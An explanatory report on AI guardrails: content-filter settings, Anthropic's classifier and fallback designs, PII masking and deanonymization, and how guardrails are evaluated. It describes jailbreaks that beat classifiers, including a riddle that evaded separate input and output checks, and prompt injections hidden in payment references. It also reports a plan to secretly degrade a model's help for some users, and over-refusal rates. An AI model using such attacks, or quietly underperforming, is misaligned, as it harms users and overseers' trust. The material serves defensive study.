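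AWS and Google Cloud grade their filters by confidence, while Microsoft grades by severity. On AWS or Google Cloud, even the most lenient active setting could block the insult, because the filter is so sure of it. Microsoft's most lenient setting would pass it. No conversion exists between the two scales, and the names of the settings make the comparison harder still, so it is safest to go by what each one flags:

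| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the most | High: any confidence from low upwards | Low and above: any confidence from low upwards | Low: any severity from low upwards |
| In between | Medium: medium or high confidence | Medium and above: medium or high confidence | Medium: medium or high severity |
| Flags the least | Low: high confidence only | High: high confidence only | High: high severity only |

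Microsoft's documentation mislabels Low as the "least restrictive" setting and High as the "most restrictive". By its own description, Low flags everything that High flags and more. The troubleshooting advice repeats the mistake, listing a High setting as a possible cause of legitimate content being blocked. An operator who trusted the labels and chose High for a children's app would get the weakest protection available.

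Google Cloud advises against its "Low and above" setting for general harmful content because of false positives, and suggests starting at "High" for hate speech and harassment. AWS lets operators choose different filter strengths for prompts and responses. The bank could turn off the insults filter for customers' messages, since a customer who has been charged twice may have good reason to be rude, and set it to "High" for the agent's replies.

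### Classifiers at the AI laboratories

AI developers also run filters on their own models, mainly against rarer and much more serious harms. Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025 to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial training examples and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

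In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system required 23.7% more computing power and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

Judging inputs and outputs separately also missed harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a riddle in which "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" combine to make "winter's breath". The model's answer looks like poetry without the clues in the question, which identify the product as hydrochloric acid. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It resisted attacks better but required 50% more computation.

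The final system, which Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, saves that cost by working in two stages:

1. A linear probe checks every exchange. As Claude processes each token it produces activations, which are lists of numbers inside the network. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. A running average over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from stopping a reply.
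2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and decides whether to block.

The probe needs little computation because it uses activations Claude has already computed. In the researchers' example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Training the probe was harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The researchers gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it wasn't penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

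For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe would have sent about 550 to the second stage, and the system would have refused 5. So a false alarm from the probe usually uses a little extra computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal.

| Design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
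|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The table shows compute use relative to the older filters, not to Claude itself. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude. The improvement in refusals is much less clear than the improvement in compute. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% refusal rate it published in 2025 to 0.05%. But the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues ran for this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

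A bank that rents Claude through a cloud service could not build such a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations. It could still copy the two-stage arrangement by putting a small guard model in front of a larger one.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a less capable Opus model usually answers it. Anthropic argued at launch that this is a far better experience than a refusal. Switching to a weaker model makes sense because Fable 5 might help an attacker with a cyberattack or a pathogen in ways the weaker model could not. It would be useless against insults or hate speech, which hardly require an advanced model.

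A softer penalty also let Anthropic launch with very broad filters. The company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology dropped by about 85%. As a safety margin, the classifier still blocks some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very likely harmless. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to trigger the fallback.

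Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how conversations with Fable 5 and 5.1 move to another model when classifiers flag content. Claude Opus 5 takes over for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, memory and search results, so a web page can cause a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Developers who use Claude through its API must set up the fallback themselves, or a blocked request stops. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic has kept safeguards in its Fable models that block or limit risky uses.

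Users need to know when a switch happens. In its system card for Fable 5, a report on the model, Anthropic wrote that it planned to make the model less effective when users asked for help building advanced language models, without telling them (quoted in Willison, 2026). After protests, the company replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback.

Even a visible fallback can make a model hard to assess. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

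Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, is not comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects.

### Filters for prompt attacks

Suppliers usually sell content filters alongside filters for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Content filters classify text by subject, while these prompt-attack filters are meant to catch attempts to take control of the model, whatever the text is about.

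An order to refund £500, hidden in a payment reference, is an attack because its author wants the agent to act without the bank's authority, but it contains nothing hateful, sexual or violent. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but uses no trick. If the same person asks the model to play a character who has no safety rules and then repeats the request, both the harmful-content filter and the attack filter should react.

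Microsoft lists user prompt attacks and indirect attacks as separate risks. The distinction is useful for an agent because a user types the first kind, while the second arrives in material such as a document or web page. Google Cloud uses one filter for both injection and jailbreaks, to stop text from making a model ignore its instructions, reveal sensitive information or perform unintended actions. Google Cloud advises starting this filter at a less sensitive setting, but suggests that the most sensitive one may be suitable where a missed attack would have serious consequences.

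### A nurse, a complaint and a novel

A nurse's question about how much paracetamol would be dangerous for a 50-kilogram patient could be worded almost identically to a question from someone researching suicide methods. Microsoft's definitions treat self-harm terms in a medical context as safe, but place research into suicide methods at high severity, which every active setting blocks. If the nurse mentions her ward, the filter can use that context, although anyone can claim to be a nurse. Google Cloud's Model Armor evaluates each message separately, so it cannot use a mention from two messages earlier.

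A wrongly blocked nurse loses time, perhaps when she has little to spare. With a fallback like Fable 5's, she would at least get an answer from a capable model. A stricter setting can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity text is a request for advice from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide. The guardrail would block that request at the Low setting, so the operator should make sure that the prepared message at least tells the person where to find support.

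Suppose a bank customer complains that a cashier called him a racial slur, and quotes the word. Microsoft rates slurs in research papers, dictionaries and directly quoted media as low severity. Complaints aren't on that list, but this one is similar enough that a filter set to Medium would probably let it through and one set to Low would probably block it. The complaint doesn't meet AWS's definition of hate, because the customer is reporting abuse and not attacking anyone, but a filter that reacts to the word alone could still flag it with high confidence. If the bank blocked the complaint, it would silence the victim and lose the evidence. The bank should test the filter on real complaints before letting it block any.

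Context does not always lower the severity rating. Microsoft lists history among its safe contexts for violence, but rates historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium severity even when they do not endorse these events. A filter at the Medium setting could therefore block an ordinary lesson from a school's history tutor.

The novelist has the opposite problem from the school, because her work does contain violence. Microsoft rates violent scenes in fiction as low severity if they do not glorify the violence, and graphic depictions as medium. A writing app for crime novelists would therefore need the High setting, which allows both. But Microsoft also rates instructions for a violent act against a person as medium, so that setting would allow them too, whether a character recites them or a user asks for them directly.

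## Detecting and masking personal data

The bank's third rule is that its agent must mask personal data. A content filter classifies a message as a whole, but a personal-data filter has to find a few words in it and leave the rest readable, because the bank still needs to know what the customer wants.

Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Names, email addresses and account numbers qualify, and so does a complaint about a mortgage if someone can work out who made it. American documents more often use the term personally identifiable information (PII). *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (Acharya and Shrestha, 2025) defines PII as details that distinguish or trace a person, such as a date of birth, and anything that someone could link to that person, such as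 employment records. Filters look for a much shorter list of item types than either definition covers, and this gap causes many of their problems.

### Masks, pseudonyms and anonymous data

Suppose a customer writes: "Joan Pike here. You charged my husband Alan Pike twice. Please email joan.pike@example.com." The bank could treat the message in two ways before the model reads it:

| Treatment | Result |
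|---|---|
| Plain masking | {NAME} here. You charged my husband {NAME} twice. Please email {EMAIL}. |
| Consistent pseudonyms | {NAME_1} here. You charged my husband {NAME_2} twice. Please email {EMAIL_1}. |

With plain masks, the model cannot tell husband from wife if the names come up again. Pseudonyms are replacements that stay the same for each person, so the model can follow who did what. If the bank keeps a table linking each pseudonym to the real value, it can also restore the original data.

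Whether data is anonymized depends on the result, not the technique used. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, distinguishes anonymization from pseudonymization in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*. Pseudonymization weakens the link between data and a person without trying to cut it completely, while anonymization makes the data impossible to link to anyone. Truly anonymous data falls outside EU data protection law, but Joan Pike's message remains covered as long as the bank holds the table.

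It is less clear whether the message is personal data for a company that receives it without the table. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymized data is not always personal data, as Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) explains. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) accept that the answer may vary from one organisation to another. The same masked message could therefore be personal data for the bank and anonymous for a model provider that has no realistic way to identify Joan Pike.

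The European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's definition of personal data along these lines, and the regulators objected. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to defend the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymization. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Patterns and check digits

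The simplest detectors use regular expressions, or regexes, which describe patterns of characters, such as the @ sign and domain name in an email address. A regex can also require context. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, match an American ZIP code only after a state abbreviation, and a date of birth only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so that the year someone started a job stays readable.

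Many official numbers also contain a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits. To test a payment card number, software works from right to left, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a genuine card is a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment companies use for testing, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes.

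A random 16-digit order number has only a one-in-ten chance of passing the checksum used for card numbers, so the check removes most false alarms. But if a customer mistypes one digit of her card number, it fails the check, and a filter that relies on the check leaves the whole number unmasked, including the fifteen correct digits.

Names have no fixed format for a pattern to match. Yashwant and colleagues, at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, tested several designs on 100 invented CVs, each with nine items to remove. Pattern matching caught 800 of the 900 items, and the 100 it missed were all referees' names. It caught the applicants' names only because the software already knew whose CV it was handling and searched for that name. A bank could do the same for a logged-in customer's name, but not for the name of a husband she mentions.

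### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition finds names from their context in a sentence. A model trained on labelled text can mark "Greta Fontaine" as a person in "Greta Fontaine, Shift Supervisor" without having seen that name. Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines such a model with patterns, check digits and nearby words.

Presidio caught all 900 items in the CVs, as did two hybrid designs that used a model only for names and patterns for everything else. The faster hybrid took a median of 13 milliseconds per CV, compared with 38 for Presidio and 0.2 for patterns alone. A typical call to the main language model took about nine seconds, so speed is a poor reason to rely on patterns alone.

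The perfect scores deserve less weight because every CV had the same layout and the whole set used just ten first names, ten surnames and five referees. The researchers also had to write a list of exceptions, because the model labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. They expect all the designs to miss items in messier text.

In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) audited 1,000 real tutoring sessions that a company had already de-identified with a customized version of Presidio. The software had missed 159 names. In simulated examples of the same fault, it detects the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not in "Hi Alex" without the comma.

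The software had also removed a lot of mathematics. Of the 4,648 messages with redactions, 65% had lost something that was not personal data. In one, the software had apparently redacted the decimals in the answer to a division problem as a driving licence number. Zhou and colleagues never saw the original text, so they used a language model to infer from context what each redaction had replaced.

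The researchers then tested language models with instructions that explained the mathematical setting. The best set-up scored an F1 of 0.821, compared with 0.379 for Presidio. The language models may have had an advantage, because a language model also helped to label the test. Still, a bank's messages, like maths lessons, contain many numbers that aren't personal data, so a general-purpose detector is likely to make similar mistakes there.

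### Token classification

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI points out that because it can run on a laptop, unmasked text never has to leave the machine. A cloud detection service, by contrast, has to receive the data its customer wants to hide.

In the accompanying model card, OpenAI (2026) lists eight categories. Six concern private individuals: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates. The other two are account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Detection takes two steps:

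1. The model reads the text in a single pass and scores every token against 33 classes. Each category has four tags, for a token that begins an item, lies inside it, ends it, or forms the whole item by itself. That makes 32 classes, and the last one, "outside", is for all other text. The model uses the words on both sides of a token, whereas a chatbot's model sees only what came before.
2. A decoder chooses one tag for each token, subject to rules about which tags may follow each other. After "begin address", for instance, the next tag must be "inside address" or "end address".

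Software around the model can then mask the items. One of OpenAI's examples is "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." If each word counts as one token, the correct labels are:

| Word | Tag |
|---|---|
| Ben | begin person |
| Morgan | end person |
| lives | outside |
| at | outside |
| 12 | begin address |
| 3rd | inside address |
| St. | end address |

Now suppose "3rd" is harder to tag because it could also belong to a date. With invented probabilities, the model gives "begin address" 0.9 for "12" and "end address" 0.8 for "St.", but for "3rd" it gives "outside" 0.5 and "inside address" only 0.4. If the filter used the most likely tag for each word, it would mask "12" and "St." but print "3rd". That sequence scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, but the rules forbid it. The best permitted sequence is begin, inside, end, which scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.29, so the filter masks the whole address.

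Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best permitted sequence of tags without trying every combination. It also adds adjustable scores for moving from one tag to the next. An operator can use these scores to make the filter more likely to start and extend a mask, which raises recall, or less likely, which raises precision.

### What Privacy Filter's scores mean

OpenAI's headline result is an F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, a large artificial dataset in six languages. Other tests in the model card gave very different results:

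| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| SPY (legal and medical), before fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| SPY, after training on 1% of its training set | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| SPY, after training on 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Short English examples, clue before the item | 0.951 | 0.863 | Not given |
| Short English examples, clue after the item | 0.869 | 0.705 | Not given |
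| Short English examples, no clue | 0.816 | 0.584 | Not given |

Privacy Filter's first score on SPY was low largely because SPY defines personal data more narrowly than the filter does. SPY consists of invented legal questions and medical consultations, and it counts only details about the person asking as personal data. If a patient names her sister and the filter masks the name, that counts as an error. SPY also contains unusual account numbers, which lowered recall. After fine-tuning, or further training on the operator's own examples, the filter followed the narrower rule. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, Privacy Filter does not accept a written policy at run time, so an operator cannot simply write the rule down.

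Comparing tests with and without clues shows how much the filter depends on surrounding words. One example with a clue is "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", and the version without a clue is just the number. Without clues, recall for phone numbers fell from 0.919 to 0.318. Recall for email addresses fell only from 1.000 to 0.962, because an email address is recognizable by itself.

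Agents often handle bare values, such as a column of numbers that a customer lookup returns. If the bank knows which database field holds phone numbers, it should mask the whole field instead of relying on a detector.

The filter's accuracy also varies by language. In a test with a clue before each item, recall was 0.956 in English and 0.715 in Turkish, so the filter would miss about 4 items in 100 in English and 28 in Turkish. Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian were close to Turkish. The exact gap is uncertain because the model card also lists a recall of 0.863 for what appears to be the same English set and does not explain the difference. Scores varied less across languages in a separate test on PII-Masking-300k, where F1 ranged from 0.914 in Dutch to 0.934 in English.

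Unusual formats cause further errors. Recall was 0.674 on examples with digits written as words, as they might be in a phone call transcript. Precision fell to 0.273 on text in the phonetic alphabet, partly because "charlie" and "oscar" look like names.

In OpenAI's own showcase example, a sample email, the filter masks a product's launch date as a private date. This is questionable because the category is for dates that identify a private person. If the bank's filter masked every date this way, the agent could not tell which of two card charges came first.

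### What masking does to the answers

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways to protect prompts, tested Presidio combined with patterns on 500 artificial documents full of personal data. No email addresses or phone numbers got through, but 12% of people's names and 26% of organisations' names did. In an earlier run, about 80% of employee numbers leaked because their format was specific to the invented company. After the researchers added one pattern for that format, none did. A bank can probably improve its masking most easily by writing a few patterns for its own customer and account numbers.

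To measure how masking affected answer quality, the researchers had a small language model answer the original and masked versions of 50 prompts. The same model then compared the answers and preferred the answer to the original 78% of the time. On 50 prompts that contained passwords and keys, it did so 80% of the time. When a different model compared answers to 20 prompts, it preferred the answer to the original 75% of the time.

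Agyemang and colleagues describe this loss as modest, but the test does not show how large it is, because a judge may prefer an answer that is only slightly better. A larger model might also handle placeholders better. The loss occurred even with numbered, consistent placeholders, so keeping people distinct does not fully prevent it. Some loss is unavoidable because a model that receives only {ADDRESS_1} cannot detect that the customer has typed a London postcode after a Leeds street.

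### Whether an item is private at all

So far, this section has defined personal data by type. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging instead whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from, a test she called contextual integrity. A customer who applies for a mortgage expects the bank's lending team to see her salary. If the bank's AI agent tells her landlord her salary, it breaks the terms on which she shared that information. The text is identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text cannot tell them apart.

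*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 200 labelled documents, including bank statements, medical notes and computer logs. It marks some items, such as passwords, as mandatory because they are unsafe to share in any setting, and others as contextual because whether to redact them depends on facts outside the document.

Their measure, the R-Score, divides the number of mandatory items a filter masks by the total number of mandatory items plus penalties for bad masks. If a letter contains ten mandatory items, and a filter masks eight fully, half of a ninth and two harmless words, its score is 8.5 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.71. A filter can normally mask a contextual item fully or leave it alone without losing points, but it loses points for masking only part of the item.

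Privacy Filter scored 0.58, level with the best of the other small token classifiers. Large general models, which edited the documents through a file-editing tool, averaged 0.71. These scores can't be compared with an F1 of 0.960 because the formula is different and the documents are much harder. A typical document has 108 labelled items, compared with three in a typical sample from a popular dataset by the makers of PII-Masking-300k.

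The researchers also asked 85 American graduates to redact passages from 48 of the documents. The participants' majority decisions scored 0.77, and the large models averaged 0.81 on the same documents. Participants masked 89% of the mandatory items they saw but only 48% of the contextual ones. Some masked nearly every contextual item and others hardly any, so no single default setting would satisfy all of a bank's customers, and the bank has to decide who may receive which information.

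### Identifying people without names

*RedactionBench* assumes that whoever receives a document cannot look anything up elsewhere, but a language model with web search can. Earlier research by Robin Staab and colleagues found that even without search, models can infer where someone lives, what they do and roughly what they earn from cues scattered across several remarks.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify the people behind online accounts by name. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal links. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and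 $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are unusually easy to find, so the rate for users who try to stay anonymous should be lower.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested masking on 822 artificial interviews about work, generated from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Reviewers removed every personal name and any other detail that directly identified the speaker. The best of 15 model set-ups still identified 48% of the people.

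The researchers then took 143 of the interviews that at least one set-up had solved, and tried several defences against 12 of the set-ups:

| Defence | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the reviewers' removals | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing phrases that a model had learned to recognize from earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
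| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio had masked the interviews, at least one set-up could still identify the speaker in 85.3% of them. The reviewers had left little for Presidio to find, so this tests whether the ordinary phrasing that remains without the names can identify someone. A job, a project and a span of years may each apply to thousands of people, but the combination may fit only one, and none of the three resembles the items a filter is set to detect. False details protected the speakers better, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as errors in the transcript. False details would also be useless to a bank that has to answer the customer's real question.

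The 85.3% figure does not measure the risk to a bank's customers, because Wen and Li selected interviews that a model had already solved, about people who had sought publicity. They also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published after redaction, and found matches for 43, or 3.4%. Nobody has confirmed those identities. Most bank customers have a smaller public profile than a scientist who describes her research, but the bank can't tell which ones do.

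The draft EU guidelines on anonymization add an element on re-identification by inference, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026). OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter is not an anonymization tool. A bank that masks its chat records should therefore still treat them as personal data and limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

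### When the tool needs the real address

Masking personal data creates a conflict for agents that chatbots don't have, because an agent may need the data to complete its task. Joan Pike wants an email about the double charge. If the bank permanently replaces her address with {EMAIL_1}, the agent's email tool cannot send the message, but if the bank leaves the address in, the model provider receives it.

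Reversible placeholders avoid the choice. Agyemang and colleagues built them into a program that runs on the user's own machine, between the user's software and the model. For the bank's agent, the same idea would work like this:

1. Joan Pike's message arrives. The bank's software replaces her address with {EMAIL_1} and records the pair in a table that the model cannot see.
2. The model asks for a call to the email tool, with {EMAIL_1} as the recipient.
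3. The software looks up {EMAIL_1}, puts the real address into the call and runs the tool.
4. The tool returns a confirmation that contains the address. The software swaps in {EMAIL_1} again before the model reads it.
5. The model writes its final reply, and the software restores the real values before the customer sees it.

The bank would have to build the swap into its own software, since Bedrock's filter does not mask tool arguments or logs. If done properly, the swap keeps the real address away from the model provider and out of any records of the model's prompts and answers. The email service still receives the address, which it needs to send the message. The provider also receives anything the detector misses in the first step, including perhaps one name in eight at the rate Agyemang and colleagues measured.

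Small details can break the scheme. Their program replaces a placeholder with the original value only if the text matches exactly, so a model that writes "Email 1" would leave the tool without an address. Recognizing that two names refer to the same person is harder. In Yashwant and colleagues' version, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes one numbered person and a later "Andre" becomes another, so the model may take them for two men.

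Developers must also decide how long to keep the table. Agyemang and colleagues keep theirs only in memory and discard it after each request, because a saved copy could leak everything the masks hide. But an agent may need the same table for many calls. If a refund waits hours for a person's approval, the bank has to store the table and protect it as carefully as the customer records.

Placeholders also don't stop the agent from misusing data that it cannot read. Suppose a payment reference contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's account number to a stranger. The model writes an email to the stranger that contains {ACCOUNT_1}, and the software fills in the real number. The bank can reduce this danger by allowing each type of placeholder only where a tool needs it. For example, it could allow an account number in a refund call but never in the body of an email.

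For some tools, the bank can avoid the swap. The model could call the email tool with "the customer in this conversation" as the recipient, and the tool could look up the address in the bank's records. The model would then have no address to leak or get wrong, but Joan Pike could no longer ask for the reply to go to a different address.

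## How guardrails are evaluated

Evaluators run a guardrail on examples with known answers and count its errors. The result depends heavily on the examples. OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached an F1 of 0.96 on one set of documents and 0.55 on another. A bank comparing two products by their published scores therefore needs to know where the test examples came from and who decided the right answers.

### Building and labelling a test set

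Many test sets are assembled from older ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes GuardZoo, which combines parts of nine safety datasets. The researchers merged overlapping categories of harm, leaving 15. Three language models then labelled each conversation independently. If all three agreed on whether it was unsafe and on which categories applied, the researchers accepted the label. This settled the labels for 20,133 conversations, and people decided the other 12,327. The procedure saves a lot of labour, but if all three models make the same mistake, the wrong label enters the test set.

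People also disagree about what is harmful. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix. Where more than one person labelled a prompt, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the prompts were harmful, that would correspond to agreement on about 78% of all prompts. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones for only 72% of prompts.

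The researchers chose these prompts because a classifier was unsure about them, and agreement is higher on ordinary ones. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano, a small general model, agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77 on WildGuardMix and 0.84 on another dataset. But good guard models differ most on the hard prompts, so a gap of a point or two between them may be due more to the labels than to the models.

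*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-examines the prompts that its guard model passed but benchmarks had labelled harmful. It reports that 77% of these apparent misses were labelling mistakes, in which benchmarks had marked things like obvious exaggeration or harmless humour about demographic groups as harmful. The model's developers have an interest in that conclusion, and they judged the labels by their own written rules. Still, annotators who follow cautious instructions may well mark doubtful cases as harmful.

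The bank would learn more from a test set of its own customers' messages. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on scam detection, recommends pairing each attack with a harmless counterpart that has similar surface features, such as urgency or a request for money. Without such pairs, a filter that flags every urgent message could look very accurate.

### Choosing a threshold

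Developers normally choose a filter's threshold on one part of the labelled data, the validation set, and measure the filter on the rest. Tuning the threshold on the test examples would overstate how well the filter performs on new messages. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the researchers tried many thresholds on the validation set, kept the one with the best F1 and used it unchanged in all later tests.

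An operator can also choose a threshold by first setting a limit on false alarms. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own product, uses the threshold with the highest F1 among those that wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless items. The limit is based on operators' reports that, above roughly that rate, users tire of false alarms and start to ignore or bypass the detector. Such a limit can change which filter looks best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the models that ranked examples best overall did not always perform best at low false positive rates.

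A threshold that works on one group of users may not work on another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On a second public collection, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts. A bank that keeps a supplier's default setting could get two or three times as many false alarms as it expected.

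Karne could hardly set a stable threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's scores clustered so close to 1 that the threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of requests received a different verdict from one run to the next, so Karne ran the model three times and took the majority verdict.

### What a single score hides

F1 can also be written as a formula with counts:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

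A missed violation and a wrongly flagged message lower the score in the same way, so very different filters can tie. Here are two invented ones, tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages:

| Filter | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 800 | 200 | 0 | 88.9% |
| Strict | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 88.9% |

A company that screens orders for dangerous chemicals would probably want the strict filter, and a bank's help desk the lenient one.

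F1 also leaves out harmless messages that the filter correctly passes. If most of a test set is harmful, a filter can block much legitimate use and still score very well. For example, if a test set has 900 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, a filter that catches all 900 but blocks 40 of the harmless ones has an F1 of 97.8% and a false positive rate of 40%.

Some evaluations avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a filter gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. AUROC can be just as misleading. On one version of Karne's test, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 45% of the harmful requests at the 1% threshold.

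Results are clearer when developers publish the false positive rate and the share of harmful prompts missed separately, as HaloGuard's developers do for the two sizes of their model. They suggest the smaller model, which has a false positive rate of 4.3%, for routine checks, and the larger one, which misses 7.7% of harmful prompts, for uses where a miss would be more serious.

A filter's rates of missed violations and false alarms apply only to the kind of material it was tested on. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless items in both, 9% and 10%.

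### Calibration

To measure a guard model's calibration, researchers sort its verdicts into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. If a band holds 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and 80 of them are right, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all bands, weighted by the number of verdicts in each.

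Guard models tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several of them, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Even two of the better-calibrated models had average calibration errors above 10%. LLaDA-Guard achieved 9% in 2026, a modest improvement.

Overconfidence makes a threshold less useful. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes few verdicts. The operator also cannot identify doubtful cases to send to a slower, more careful check.

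A guard that is well calibrated on a test set may be poorly calibrated in use, because calibration depends on how common harmful texts are. Lek and colleagues convert their guard's score into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. On that assumption, 90% confidence means odds of nine to one that a text is harmful. If only one text in 1,000 is actually harmful, the odds before the check are 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 999, which is a probability below 1%.

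### When harm is rare

The same arithmetic applies to a filter's flags. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It checks one million requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Number of requests | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

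Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of 8.7%. Catching every harmful request would raise precision only to 9.1%, because the wrong flags come from the much larger number of harmless requests. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* calculates that a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would reach a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, so more than half of its flags would still be wrong.

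Operators rarely know exactly how common harm is, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests limiting checks to important decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. The bank might run its strictest filter on requests to move money and leave questions about opening hours unchecked.

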